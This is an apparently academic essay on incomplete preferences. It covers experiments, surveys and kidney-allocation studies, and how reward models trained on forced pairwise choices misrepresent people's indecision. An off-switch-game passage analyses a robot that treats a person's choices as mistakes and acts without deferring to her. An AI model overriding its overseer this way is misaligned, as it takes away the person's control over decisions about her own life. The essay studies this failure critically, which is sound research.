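| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Postponing a choice of headset | 35% | not comparable | Wanting information or avoiding effort |
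| Gerasimou | Choices that fit a model with gaps best | 22% | not comparable | A more flexible model fits more mistakes |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, direct | Saying "I don't know" | 39% | 3% | Wanting a mixture |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, indirect | Reversing a stated preference | 95% | 14% | Random error |
| Halevy and colleagues | Ranges that complete, convex preferences cannot explain | 73% | 17% | Misreading the question, or error |

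The percentages of people are hard to compare because they depend on how many questions each person answered. Someone who has a gap in 3% of comparisons probably won't reveal it in 10 questions but probably will in 50. The percentages of decisions are a better guide, and they suggest that gaps are real but uncommon when people compare small, simple gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forcing people to choose between such gambles probably gives a fairly good picture of their tastes.

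How often people report indecision also depends on what happens when they do. Nielsen and Rigotti review earlier studies in which people compared sums of money with lotteries. In experiments that Michèle Cohen and colleagues published in 1985 and 1987, subjects who answered "I do not know" let the experimenter choose for them, and only about 10% of subjects showed indecision. Robin Cubitt and colleagues let people say they were unsure but still asked them for an exact switching point, which determined the payment, and 87% said they were unsure at least once. Perhaps people often have trouble ranking options but seldom mind enough to let someone else choose.

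Halevy and colleagues designed their experiment so that any gap in preferences would come from beliefs, while Nielsen and Rigotti tried to separate beliefs from tastes. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 47% of subjects were unsure how likely the word of the day was to be a verb, and 43% of those subjects reported a gap at least once. But so did 36% of the subjects who were sure of the probability. One subject put the probability at exactly 40% and still could not make 14 of the comparisons.

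Nielsen and Rigotti then repeated the experiment with about 300 new subjects and told them the exact probability. 37% reported a gap, almost the same share as before. They conclude that most of the gaps in their experiment come from tastes, in particular from people not knowing how much risk they are willing to take.

So people can have gaps of both kinds, and the two experiments do not conflict. But we cannot say that one source matters more in general, because an experimenter's choice of task can make either beliefs or tastes the main source of difficulty.

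### From gambles to futures

The distinction between beliefs and tastes affects how much these results count against Russell's claim. Gaps about which shape is larger would disappear once someone measured the shapes. Like the gaps in Bewley's theory, they are not counterexamples to Russell's claim, even if all of Halevy and colleagues' subjects had them. The gaps that Nielsen and Rigotti found when people knew the exact odds are more relevant, because Russell also describes preferences among lotteries over futures. If people cannot say how much risk to take with a few dollars, they may also have trouble with risks to their health or career. But gaps in preferences about risk do not bear on whether people can rank two futures that are certain.

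Choices between headsets or between gift cards are closer to the choice between films in one way, since people compare things they will definitely receive. They are also closer to the woman's choice between her parents and research, because the options differ in kind and not only in how much money they pay. But a subject who hesitates between a bookshop card and a restaurant card may not know which she will have more use for next month, and she could find out by watching a film of next month.

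Two findings give some reason to expect more gaps between futures than between gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects reported more gaps when the payoffs were further apart, and Halevy and colleagues' subjects were more likely to give ranges when they had to combine two lengths. The woman's futures differ in far more than two respects, and they can't be measured in a common unit such as dollars.

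This argument needs care, because difficulty can come from the calculation as well as the values. In another version of their experiment, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs and wrote others as needlessly complicated formulas. The share of subjects who reported at least one gap rose to 76%. This shows that people are willing to say they do not know, but the gaps came from missing facts and unfinished arithmetic. Both would disappear if the subjects watched Russell's films, so the 76% is not an estimate of how often people would be unable to rank futures.

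Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects also spent little time on each comparison, an average of 10.5 seconds before reporting a gap and 8.8 seconds before reporting a preference. Someone choosing between two careers may think about it for months. Longer thought could close many of the gaps, as it may have done for the people who became more consistent with headsets, or it could reveal conflicts that people don't notice in ten seconds.

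To find a lasting gap in people's preferences, an experimenter would have to give them the relevant facts and plenty of time, and then let them remain undecided. The closest approach is the version of the headset experiment in which people could try on the headsets before their final choice. But everyone had to pick a headset in that final choice, so we cannot tell whether anyone's preferences still had a gap.

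## Surveys of life situations and moral choices

Researchers can use surveys to ask about outcomes they cannot deliver in an experiment, such as perfect health or years of a stranger's life. Nobody gains or loses anything by the answers, but the options are much closer to the futures in Russell's films than headsets or small bets are.

### Comparing one's own life with another

Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with imaginary ones. They ran the survey in February 2022, in a panel of households drawn at random from the population register. It described each life by monthly income and by scores out of 100 for health and social relations. Respondents' own scores came from their answers to earlier surveys, and they could correct them. Each imaginary life had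 perfect scores but a lower income, and was otherwise the same as the respondent's own. Respondents had to say which life they would choose "without a doubt", or answer "I don't know".

Each question depended on the answer before it. Suppose a respondent has 2,000 euros a month. The first question asks her to compare her own life with an imaginary one in which she has perfect health and social relations but 1,000 euros a month. If she prefers the imaginary life, the next question lowers its income to 500 euros. If she then prefers her own life, the one after that raises it to 750. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after ten questions it is about two euros wide. The range narrows around her *equivalent income*, the monthly income at which a life with perfect health and social relations would be exactly as good for her as the life she has.

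If she answers "I don't know" at 750 euros, the questions stop. Her equivalent income is then an interval, from 500 to 1,000 euros. Burone and Decancq found that 26% of respondents gave this answer at some point, and 18% did so within the first four questions.

They argue that these people were not just careless. Respondents took longer over the questions they answered with "I don't know" than over the others. People in worse health gave this answer more often, perhaps because perfect health was further from the life they knew. People who said the questions had made them think also gave it more often, but so did people who found the questions unclear, and that last link was, if anything, stronger.

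Burone and Decancq decline to say what causes the gaps. People may find unfamiliar trade-offs hard to think about, they may not have finished forming a preference, or the parts of a life may be incommensurable. Only incommensurability would clearly make a gap permanent.

Some respondents may also have been indifferent, since the survey had no answer for "equally good". Indifference is a likely explanation for the 8% who first said "I don't know" at the fifth question or later. By then the range was at most a sixteenth of their income, or 125 euros for someone with 2,000, so the two lives were probably almost equally good to them. Indifference is a less likely explanation for the 18% who stopped earlier, but one more question, known as the small-improvement test, could have helped to settle this. If the respondent who hesitated at 750 euros had also hesitated at 800, she could not have been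 indifferent at 750, provided that her preferences are transitive.

The answers a questionnaire allows can change what people report. In *When conflict induces the expression of incomplete preferences*, Deparis, Mousseau and colleagues (2012) had people compare pairs in which each option was better on some criterion. When both options had large advantages, people who could call them incomparable did so more often, while people who could only state a preference or indifference more often said they were indifferent. So a questionnaire that doesn't let people call options incomparable can make incomparability look like indifference. The Dutch survey may have done the reverse, making indifference look like incomparability.

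### From intervals to a ranking

Burone and Decancq wanted to know who is worst off, which requires ranking people by how well their lives are going. Intervals make this difficult. If Marieke's equivalent income lies between 400 and 1,600 euros and Pieter's is exactly 900, we can't tell from her answers which of them is worse off.

Burone and Decancq prove that only one family of measures satisfies four conditions:

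- Two people with the same interval are equally well off.
- If both ends of one person's interval are at least as high as another's, she is at least as well off.
- A rise in the upper end makes up for a fall in the lower end at a fixed rate, which depends on a weight *α* between 0 and 1.
- If the interval is a single number, that number measures the person's well-being.

A person's well-being must then be (1 − *α*) times the lower end of her interval plus *α* times the upper end. Marieke's life counts as 400 euros if *α* is 0 and as 1,600 if *α* is 1. She is worse off than Pieter if *α* is below about 0.42 and better off if it is above that, but the four conditions don't determine the value of *α*.

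The third condition matters most in this proof because it already assumes a fixed rate of exchange between the two ends. Burone and Decancq say they chose this restriction to keep the measure simple. Someone could reject it and, for example, give the lower end more weight when a person is poor. But they would still need some way to weigh one end against the other, and people's answers do not provide one.

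The same formula could fill a gap in one person's ranking. Suppose the respondent whose interval runs from 500 to 1,000 euros really cannot rank her life against perfect health and social relations on 700 euros. With an *α* of 0.5, her life counts as 750 euros and ranks above that alternative, but with an *α* of 0.25 it counts as 625 euros and ranks below it. A machine that used either value would add a preference she doesn't have.

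About 88% of all pairs of respondents stay in the same order whatever the weight *α* is. But the weight greatly affects who ranks as worst off. Of the people in the bottom tenth when *α* is 0, only 42% are still there when *α* is 1.

| | Worst-off tenth, *α* = 0 | Worst-off tenth, *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who said "I don't know" | 65% | 20% |
| Average monthly income | 1,606 euros | 1,075 euros |

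The average income in the whole sample was 1,798 euros. So a government that used the lower end of each interval as a precaution would give priority to many people with fairly ordinary incomes because they had hesitated. Burone and Decancq add that this might give people a reason to claim to be undecided.

The survey probably exaggerates this effect because it stopped before finding the edges of each gap. About 5% of respondents said "I don't know" to the first question, so their recorded intervals run from zero to their entire income. Few of them would have hesitated over perfect health with no income at all, but they were never asked about it. A well-paid person among them could be in the bottom tenth by the lower end of her interval and in the top tenth by the upper end. About 11% of the people in the bottom tenth moved to the top tenth in this way. With further questions, more than 42%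 would probably have stayed in the bottom tenth. The theorem would still hold, because it does not depend on how wide the intervals are.

### Who should get the kidney

Some AI researchers want machines to learn to make moral decisions from the people affected, usually from their choices between pairs of options. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when those people would rather not choose. Its online survey asked Americans which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children, and were told that the patient who missed out would probably die within a year.

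In the first study, 62 people judged 15 pairs of patients and could choose to flip a coin. Another 60 judged the same pairs but had to pick a patient. The first group chose to flip a coin in 275 of their 930 answers, or 30%.

If a coin flip meant that the two patients were equally deserving, the group that had to choose should have split evenly in those cases, and the more popular patient in each pair would have won 77% of that group's votes. If we ignore the coin flips instead, the figure should have been 89%. The actual figure was 83%, and McElfresh and colleagues reject both predictions. If the two groups were alike, and people who picked a patient would have picked the same one without the option to flip a coin, about seven in ten of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient. In one pair, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, but 54 of the 60 who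 had to choose picked the same patient.

Many of the people who flipped a coin therefore leaned towards one patient. That counts against exact indifference, but it does not show that they had a gap in their preferences. McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two patients who are alike except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker when they have to choose, but most flip a coin when they can. They can evidently compare the two patients, but they may think that one drink a week should not decide who lives.

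Small-improvement tests assume that people will at least choose a slightly improved option, A+, over the original, A. This is a problem in moral cases, where many people would not act on a slight improvement even when nothing else differed. Their answers are about the right way to decide, and a person can think a coin toss is the right way to decide while preferring one of the results.

In the second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of when people flip a coin. They analysed two groups of 132 people, only one of which had the option to flip, and gave each person 40 random pairs. They fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. The figures below are for the 106 people who flipped at least once.

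| When the model predicts a coin flip | People it fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients are close in value | 29 |
| The patients are far apart in value | 11 |
| Both patients have a low value | 8 |
| Both patients have a high value | 22 |
| Neither patient is sufficiently ahead on every feature | 0 |

A neural network fitted another 30 people best, though it doesn't explain why they hesitated. A standard choice model or random choice fitted the remaining six.

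None of the five explanations was clearly the best, but the most successful one resembles Luce's just-noticeable difference. McElfresh and colleagues link it to Chang's idea of parity, but parity in Chang's sense does not mean that two options are close together on a single scale.

The study cannot show whether these people had complete rankings, because it assumes that each of them has a utility function. The models differ in when a person declines to act on it. The last model comes closest to describing a gap in someone's ranking, since it compares the patients one feature at a time. Its failure is some evidence that people do trade one feature against another. But none of the models tests whether people might do so within a range of acceptable rates, like the shopper who is sure only that an apple is worth between one and two oranges.

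### How people reach an answer

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about similar choices and asked for their reasons. Everyone judged two pairs of patients on which many people in an earlier study had changed their answers when asked again. The interviewees disagreed about both pairs, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

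Most of them liked the idea of giving each feature a weight, and they could say which features mattered more to them but not how much more. We would expect this if people had a range of acceptable rates, but they might instead have exact weights that they cannot put into words.

When the features favoured different patients, people simplified the choice by ignoring small differences, counting points in favour of each patient, or deciding by a single feature. One interviewee said that "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years" the patients could expect to live. This may have been a way to avoid a comparison the interviewee could not make, though someone who saw only the choice would take it for a preference.

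During the interviews, six people said they were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One of the four first said that a patient's working hours after the operation should not count, but then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Before the interview, these people may not have had a settled ranking for a machine to learn.

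Even a firm rule may not produce one. Another interviewee looked first at how many years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependants only if the years were close. Suppose that "close" means a difference of no more than five years, and that there are three patients:

- X would gain 20 years and has no dependants.
- Y would gain 16 years and has one dependant.
- Z would gain 12 years and has two dependants.

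The rule favours Y over X and Z over Y because the years in each pair are close, so the choice is based on dependants. But it favours X over Z, because a difference of eight years is too large to ignore. Someone who follows this rule can answer every question about these patients, but her answers form a cycle, like those of Russell's pizza customer.

Messerli and Reuter (2017), in *Hard Cases of Comparison*, found that a significant majority of people violated transitivity in hard cases, where people judge neither option better but do not think them equally good. Raleigh's warning therefore applies, and we cannot infer a gap from these people's judgments, though they have no total ranking whether or not there is a gap.

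Messerli and Reuter also devised a test of whether people regard the options as incomparable. In some hard cases people did not, and Messerli and Reuter think parity or rough equality explains the results better. This fits Chang's claim that hard choices still involve comparison. It is weaker evidence about whether parity exists, because people may believe a comparison is possible when it is not.

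### Refusing to trade

Psychologists use the terms "protected values" and "sacred values" for values that people refuse to exchange for anything else, like time with one's wife in Raz's example. Keswani and colleagues interviewed someone who came close to such a refusal. This person did not know how to weigh one child losing a parent against two children losing a parent, because the suffering was enormous in both cases.

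The interviewee still ranked the patients after refusing one trade-off. To let other features settle the choice, they decided to count only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, and this made the rest of the comparison easier.

Other refusals may reflect a complete ranking. A person who will not leave her parents for any amount of money may always put family first, and her preferences are incomplete only if she refuses to rank the two options at all. It is hard to tell which attitude she has from the refusal alone, so we would have to ask whether she thinks taking the money would be worse or thinks the two should not be compared.

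People may also refuse to choose because they do not want to be responsible. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in which people facing moral choices did not want to "play god" and preferred to leave the decision to somebody or something else. One person interviewed about kidney allocation liked the idea of a computer doing the calculation, so that they would not feel guilty about the result. Such a person may still know which patient they want to live. If a coin toss were used to decide, we could find out by asking them, before the coin landed, which result they were hoping for.

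### Answers without stakes

Subjects in the experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues paid a small sum to postpone a choice between real goods. Respondents to the Dutch survey could say "I don't know" without paying, and doing so ended the questions early. The longer response times make it unlikely that most people were only trying to finish sooner. But a respondent who will never face the choice has little reason to spend a week thinking about it, and some of the 26% might have found a preference if they had done so.

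The survey may also have missed some gaps in people's preferences. A respondent without a preference could click on one of the lives and lose nothing, and the survey could record at most one "I don't know" from each person. By a rough count, about 3% of all answers were "I don't know". That is close to the figure for Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles, but their subjects could give the answer as often as they liked.

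Russell too asks people to compare lives they will mostly never lead, so being hypothetical does not by itself make these questions a poor test of his claim. The greater difference is that Russell's viewers experience each life in detail, while the Dutch respondents saw three numbers. Someone who has been ill for years may know as little about perfect health as Russell knows about durian. Four of the kidney interviewees also said they needed more information about the patients.

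A few Dutch respondents rejected the questions themselves. One objected that if his or her income were halved, the other two scores could not both be 100. Burone and Decancq excluded this respondent and 28 others because their comments suggested misunderstanding or a lack of engagement. But the objection is a reasonable prediction, since losing half of one's income could well affect one's health and friendships. The survey asked people to vary separately things that would often change together in a real future. Films of whole lives would show those connections, and some people who hesitated over the numbers might then know which life they preferred.

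Others might find the films harder to compare, because they would see more reasons to choose each one. Researchers could begin to find out by giving the panel members who said "I don't know" fuller descriptions and several weeks to think, then asking them again.

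## What a machine learns from forced comparisons

The Dutch respondents could answer "I don't know", but people whose choices train AI systems usually can't. A developer has a language model write two answers to the same request and asks someone to pick the better one. The developer uses many such picks to train a reward model, which gives every answer a single score, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone who finds the two answers incomparable has no way to report it.

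### Fitting scores to choices

Reward models often rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option X a score *s*(X), and the chance that a person picks X over Y depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(Y) − *s*(X)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the person's picks most probable. We can start with any scores and correct them after each comparison, raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's. The lower the probability the model gave the winner, the larger the correction. The scores settle when each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. In a reward model, a neural network computes the scores from the text, so each correction also shifts the scores of similar texts.

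Suppose the woman compares staying near her parents (A), going abroad for research (B), and staying near them and getting an extra 500 euros a year (A+). She judges each pair 100 times and has to pick one future each time.

| Pair | Her picks | Prediction of the best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A 50, B 50 | B 68% |
| A+ or B | A+ 50, B 50 | A+ 68% |
| A+ or A | A+ 99, A 1 | A+ 81% |

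No scores can fit these picks exactly. She splits evenly between A and B, and between A+ and B, so all three would need equal scores. But then she would also split evenly between A and A+, and she picks A+ 99 times.

The best fit gives A a score of −0.74, B a score of 0 and A+ a score of 0.74. We can check this by counting wins. A+ won 149 of its 200 comparisons, and the model predicts 67.6 wins against B and 81.4 against A, which add up to 149. B won 100 of 200, as predicted, and A won 51.

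The model therefore ranks A+ first, B second and A last, although her only clear preference is for A+ over A, and it understates that preference. A machine that always takes the highest-scoring option will choose A+ over B every time, although she chose B half the time.

More data of the same kind won't correct this. If she made 10,000 comparisons per pair in the same proportions, the scores would stay the same and only the machine's uncertainty about them would shrink. Someone who compared the predictions with her picks would notice the problem, because the model predicts that she takes A over A+ about 19 times in 100 and she did so once. But if each pair comes up only once, there are no frequencies to check.

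The kind of error depends on which options are in the data. Suppose we add B+, going abroad with an extra 500 euros, and she behaves as in the two-sided test. She picks B+ over B 99 times in 100 and splits evenly whenever the choice is between staying and going abroad. The best fit now gives A and B the same score, and A+ and B+ a higher one. It predicts that she will take A+ over B, and B+ over A, about 75% of the time. The model now treats her gap as indifference, which a little money can settle, whereas with three futures it treated the gap as a ranking.

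### A rational person who looks irrational

A wrong score can also affect whether a machine lets people overrule it. Benavoli and colleagues study this in a version of the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. A robot learns about a person's utility from her choices and then proposes a change. It can make the change at once, leave things as they are, or defer to her. If it defers, she can let the robot go ahead or switch it off.

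With a single utility function, the robot's best action depends on how reliable she is and how much it knows:

- If she always picks the better option, the robot loses nothing by deferring. If it is also uncertain about her utility, deferring is the best thing it can do.
- If she sometimes picks the worse option by mistake and the robot is certain of her utility, it never defers, because asking her could only make the result worse.
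- If she makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain, the answer depends on which problem is greater.

Benavoli and colleagues then give the person two utility functions. When she has to compare options that the two functions rank differently, she combines the functions using a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next. They prove that a robot will model her as having a single utility function and making mistakes. These apparent mistakes are more frequent when the two functions conflict and disappear when they agree.

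For example, the woman's scores for family and work are 8.5 and 4.5 in A+, and 5 and 7 in B. Suppose the weight she gives family averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She then picks A+ over B whenever the weight is above about 0.42, which is about 80% of the time. She always picks A+ over A, because A+ is better on both scores.

Now suppose she is about to go abroad (B) and the robot could arrange for her to stay with the extra money (A+). If the robot is certain that her true weight is one half, it values A+ at 6.5 and B at 6, and treats one in five of her choices as a mistake. By its estimate, acting at once is worth 6.5 and asking her is worth only 6.4 on average, so it acts without asking. Yet she has made no mistake, since she doesn't prefer either future to the other.

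Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of aligning AI systems is "flawed from the start", but their result applies only to a robot that has no uncertainty about the person's utility. A robot that is unsure of that utility may still defer to the person. In 1,000 simulated games, the robot learned from 30 noisy choices and never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility. This part of their case is an argument against overconfident machines, whether or not people's preferences are incomplete.

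One proposed remedy is to let a person pick both options when she can't choose between them. The robot then learns several utility functions and compares options by dominance. In one simulation, it received 100 such answers and recovered both of a simulated person's utility functions, apart from differences in scale that wouldn't affect her choices. But the designers had told the robot how many functions she had and what rule she used to choose, which real people don't tell it.

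When the robot allows for incomparability, deferring to a rational person is never worse than its other actions, but it may not be better. In the example, a woman who leaves the status quo only for something she prefers would refuse the robot's proposal and keep B. Deferring therefore leads to (5, 7), while acting at once leads to (8.5, 4.5), and neither option is better on both scores. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot then remains undecided and takes no action. This protects her choice, but it depends on a rule for what to do when undecided, which the utility functions alone don't supply. If she also makes real mistakes, a robot that is certain of both functions will still override her.

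### Errors in the weights

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, measure how much forced answers can mislead a machine. They suppose a person has several priorities, each with a weight. For any question, they add up the weighted evidence for each option separately. The person is indifferent if there is little evidence on either side, and in conflict if there is plenty on both sides and the two totals are close.

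Suppose the woman gives family and work equal weight, and counts as in conflict when the points for staying and the points for going differ by less than a quarter of their total. Between A (8, 4) and B (5, 7), each side gets 1.5 points, so she is in conflict. Between A+ and B, staying gets 1.75 points and going gets 1.25. The difference is a sixth of the total, so she is still in conflict, and the small improvement has not settled the choice. An extra 750 euros a year would settle it.

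In the simulations, a rule had to choose one of five candidates, each described by five features, as it might in allocating kidneys. A simulated person compared pairs of candidates, which a learning algorithm selected because they were expected to be most informative. The algorithm was designed for answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Flanigan and Si repeated the process for 40 random sets of weights. When the person was undecided, she answered in one of three ways that the algorithm was not designed for: she tossed a coin, went by the most important feature that clearly favoured one candidate, or chose the candidate more like herself.

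| How she answers when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate more like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses measure how much worse the candidates chosen with the learned weights are than those chosen with the true weights. The average loss is a share of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible difference. The error in the weights was 14% to 24% of the maximum. The algorithm overrated a feature when the person chose by that one feature, and its weights shifted towards the person's own characteristics when they favoured candidates similar to themselves.

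The average losses are small because slightly wrong weights usually select the same candidate, or one nearly as good. This is reassuring for a rule that handles ordinary cases, but less so for a machine that searches many possible futures for the one with the highest score, since the search may find the unusual cases where the weights cause the largest errors.

Flanigan and Si also identify an error that has nothing to do with hesitation. Suppose someone wants two goods shared equally between two people, and a machine asks her about each good separately. Who should get one good depends on who gets the other. If she considers both possibilities for the other good, the reasons on each side cancel out, and her answers reveal nothing about her wish for equality. If she also slightly prefers a relative, the machine will learn only that preference and give the relative both goods. No learning method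 can avoid this error if the machine asks only about each good separately.

Russell's claim is about complete futures, but people who train machines usually compare much smaller things. A person could have a total ranking of futures and still care about patterns that never show up when she compares futures one part at a time.

### Letting people report indecision

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated person say that she was undecided, and compared four conditions. In the most favourable forced condition, she always gave an answer, and her answers fitted the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. In the second, the algorithm discarded every question on which she was undecided. In thePthird, it used her reports of indecision as a single type of response, and in the fourth, it distinguished conflict from indifference.

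The algorithm learned much faster when it used the reports. With moderate indecision, it needed about 25 questions to bring the error in the weights below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2. After 100 questions, the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 under ideal forced answers and 0.34 when the algorithm discarded undecided answers. The average loss after 25 questions was 0.03%, compared with 1.2% and 1.8% for those two alternatives. Ideal forced answers did better only when the person was undecided about nearly everything.

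An undecided answer can be more informative than a choice because it shows that the considerations on each side are nearly balanced. If the woman picks A over B and makes no mistakes, we learn that she gives family a weight above 0.5, which leaves half of the possible range. If she reports conflict under the rule above, we learn that the weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, which is a quarter of the range.

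Separating conflict from indifference added almost nothing to the speed of learning. This does not mean that the distinction is unimportant, because the simulated person has true weights and the algorithm's task is to find them. Her answer helps to locate these weights whether she is indifferent or in conflict, and the weighted sum of her priorities gives a complete ranking even when she hesitates. Flanigan and Si use this sum to measure losses, but do not claim that it is what she prefers overall. They suggest that the same thresholds could define incomplete preferences over whole decision rules.

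Someone with a lasting gap may have no such weights. If the woman says she can't choose between A and B, the algorithm will infer that family has a weight between 0.375 and 0.625, and later answers will narrow that range towards a single number. The machine then has a total ranking again, even though it recorded her indecision. If conflict instead required only some evidence for each side, the thresholds would give the multi-utility rule, and she would prefer one option only when no priority counted against it. The machine could then learn from her reports of conflict which priorities conflicted, but not how to weigh them against each other.

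The gain in speed also depends on people reporting indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might say they are undecided too often, to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the gain may be smaller if the algorithm doesn't choose its own questions. They reread Keswani and colleagues' 20 kidney interviews for evidence that people hesitate, and found signs of indecision in 18. But those signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common even when people eventually reach a clear view.

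### Models that allow ties

In 1967, Rao and Kupper published a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. In their model, a person is likely to choose an option only if its score leads by more than a threshold. Davidson proposed another version in 1970. Flanigan and Si report that in 2024 Liu and colleagues applied such models to aligning language models and found that ignoring ties makes learning worse.

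In both versions, a tie is most likely when the two scores are equal. That makes sense for indifference and for differences too small to notice, and the best-fitting explanation in McElfresh and colleagues' kidney study was of this kind. It makes less sense for a gap in preferences. If the woman nearly always picks A+ over A but reports a tie between each of them and B, a model with a threshold can fit her answers almost perfectly by placing B midway between the two. The model would then treat two very different lives as nearly equal in value and predict that a further improvement of the same size would make her prefer to stay.

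The two-sided test shows the mistake. Suppose she also picks B+ over B 99 times in 100, and never chooses between any version of staying and any version of going. The best fit gives A and B the same score and gives A+ and B+ a higher one. The score difference is then the same for four pairs: A+ and A, B+ and B, A+ and B, and B+ and A. The model therefore has to make the same prediction for all four, which is that she will take the better-paid future about half the time and report a tie the other half. In fact she almost always takes the better-paid future in the first two pairs and never chooses in the last two.

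Benavoli and colleagues draw the same distinction between two reasons a person may pick both options. She may be unable to discern a small difference on one scale, or two utility functions may disagree. Only the disagreement is incomparability in the proper sense. A training method that adds a "tie" button collects useful evidence, but it will misrepresent that evidence if it still gives every option one score.

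### Can an optimiser find a gap?

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that a machine designed as an optimiser cannot identify incomparable options, which he calls incommensurable. One of the two basic ways to optimise for several objectives is to combine them into a single number with fixed weights, as the software in a self-driving car does when it weighs safety against comfort and progress. Every option can then be ranked by its number, so no two options come out as incomparable.

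The other way is to list the *Pareto optimal* options, those that no alternative beats on one objective without being worse on another. Such a list doesn't identify gaps either. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on it, though nobody finds it hard to choose between them. The list also doesn't separate gaps from indifference. A shopper with a fixed exchange rate of two apples for three oranges is indifferent between them, while a shopper with no fixed rate may be unable to rank them. Both shoppers get the same list, because one option has more apples and the other has more oranges.

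Wang is right that counting objectives is not enough, but the problem here is that apples and oranges are the wrong things to count. If we instead list the options that no other option beats on all of a person's own utility functions, we get exactly the gaps in her preferences. The shopper with a fixed rate has one such function, and the other shopper has at least two. An optimiser can compare options by several functions as easily as by one, but learning which functions are hers is difficult.

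Wang doubts that a machine can learn from people's choices whether they find two options incommensurable. If he picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, he may prefer Lisbon, he may have found the cities incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or he may have started without a preference and formed one by deliberating. He also claims that no study of behaviour alone can clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty.

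The narrower claim is correct, but the general one is too strong. If a person's preferences are transitive and stable, the two-sided test can rule out indifference and a fixed threshold, but not a threshold that varies from pair to pair. A machine can therefore learn much more from well-chosen questions than from a single choice.

He also considers letting people answer "incommensurable", but objects that only people with philosophical training could use that answer reliably. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment gives some reason for more optimism. Nearly all their subjects reported indifference when they compared a gamble with itself, so ordinary people seem to grasp the difference between a tie and no answer. But that is an easy case, and it doesn't show that people can tell a lasting gap in their preferences from unfinished thinking.

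### Testing an ensemble

As a possible solution, Wang suggests building an AI agent from several reward models that give the objectives slightly different weights. The agent prefers an option only if all the models rank it higher. When they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. He bases the idea on Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible orderings, with each model representing one ordering, and presents it as an untested concept.

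We can try it on the woman's scores. Let one model give family a weight of 0.7 and the other a weight of 0.3.

| Pair | Family weight 0.7 | Family weight 0.3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 7.3 to 6.8 | 5.7 to 5.2 | A+ |
| B+ or B | 6.1 to 5.6 | 6.9 to 6.4 | B+ |
| A+ or B | 7.3 to 5.6 | 5.7 to 6.4 | hard |
| B+ or A | 6.1 to 6.8 | 6.9 to 5.2 | hard |

The ensemble reproduces the two-sided pattern, which no single score can do, even with a fixed threshold. But it works only because the weights are far enough apart. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the models still disagree about A and B, but both rank A+ above B and B+ above A, so adding 500 euros to either option would decide her choice. To match her preferences, at least one model must give family a weight below about 0.42 and another must give it a weight above about 0.58.

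In the example with 100 comparisons per pair, we couldn't get these models by training several of them on her forced choices. A+ leads B in the fitted scores by about four times the standard error of that lead, so nearly all models trained on different random samples of her answers would rank A+ above B. More data would make this ranking more consistent across the models, and the ensemble would indicate a firm preference that she doesn't have.

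If the developer sets the weights by hand instead, the ensemble describes which trade-offs the developer considers permissible. It may also show gaps where there are none. The shopper with a fixed rate is indifferent between two apples and three oranges, but models with different rates will rank them differently, so the ensemble will classify the choice as hard. An ensemble can represent a gap, but someone still has to find out how wide it is for each person, and forced choices are poor evidence of that.

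### Uncertainty about one utility and a set of utilities

Two machines may store the same two weights for how much the woman values family, 0.7 and 0.3, but interpret them differently. One treats them as equally likely candidates for her single true weight. The other treats both as legitimate and neither as the true one. If they have to act now, the first averages the weights and chooses A+ over B, while the second ranks neither future above the other.

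They should also learn differently. Suppose the uncertain machine also considers a weight of 0.5, and uses the averages as Bradley-Terry scores. The woman then compares A and B 100 times and picks each 50 times. At a weight of 0.5, she would be expected to split her picks evenly. At 0.7 she would be expected to pick A 77% of the time, and at 0.3 to pick B 77% of the time. Her picks therefore raise the odds of 0.5 against either of the other weights by a factor of more than 20 million. The machine is now practically certain that she gives family and work equal weight, and it will confidently take A+ over B.

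That would be correct if she were indifferent, and better evidence would be useful if she had a hidden preference. But if she has a gap in her preferences, there is no true weight to find, and the machine's growing confidence is misplaced. In an assistance game, a machine that starts out uncertain about her preferences can therefore end up with a ranking that isn't hers.

Wang similarly contrasts his ensemble with *robust optimisation*, which looks for options that do well under a range of possible weights. As he describes it, robust optimisation assumes one of the weights is correct but unknown, whereas the ensemble assumes no single weight is correct, even for someone who knows everything relevant.

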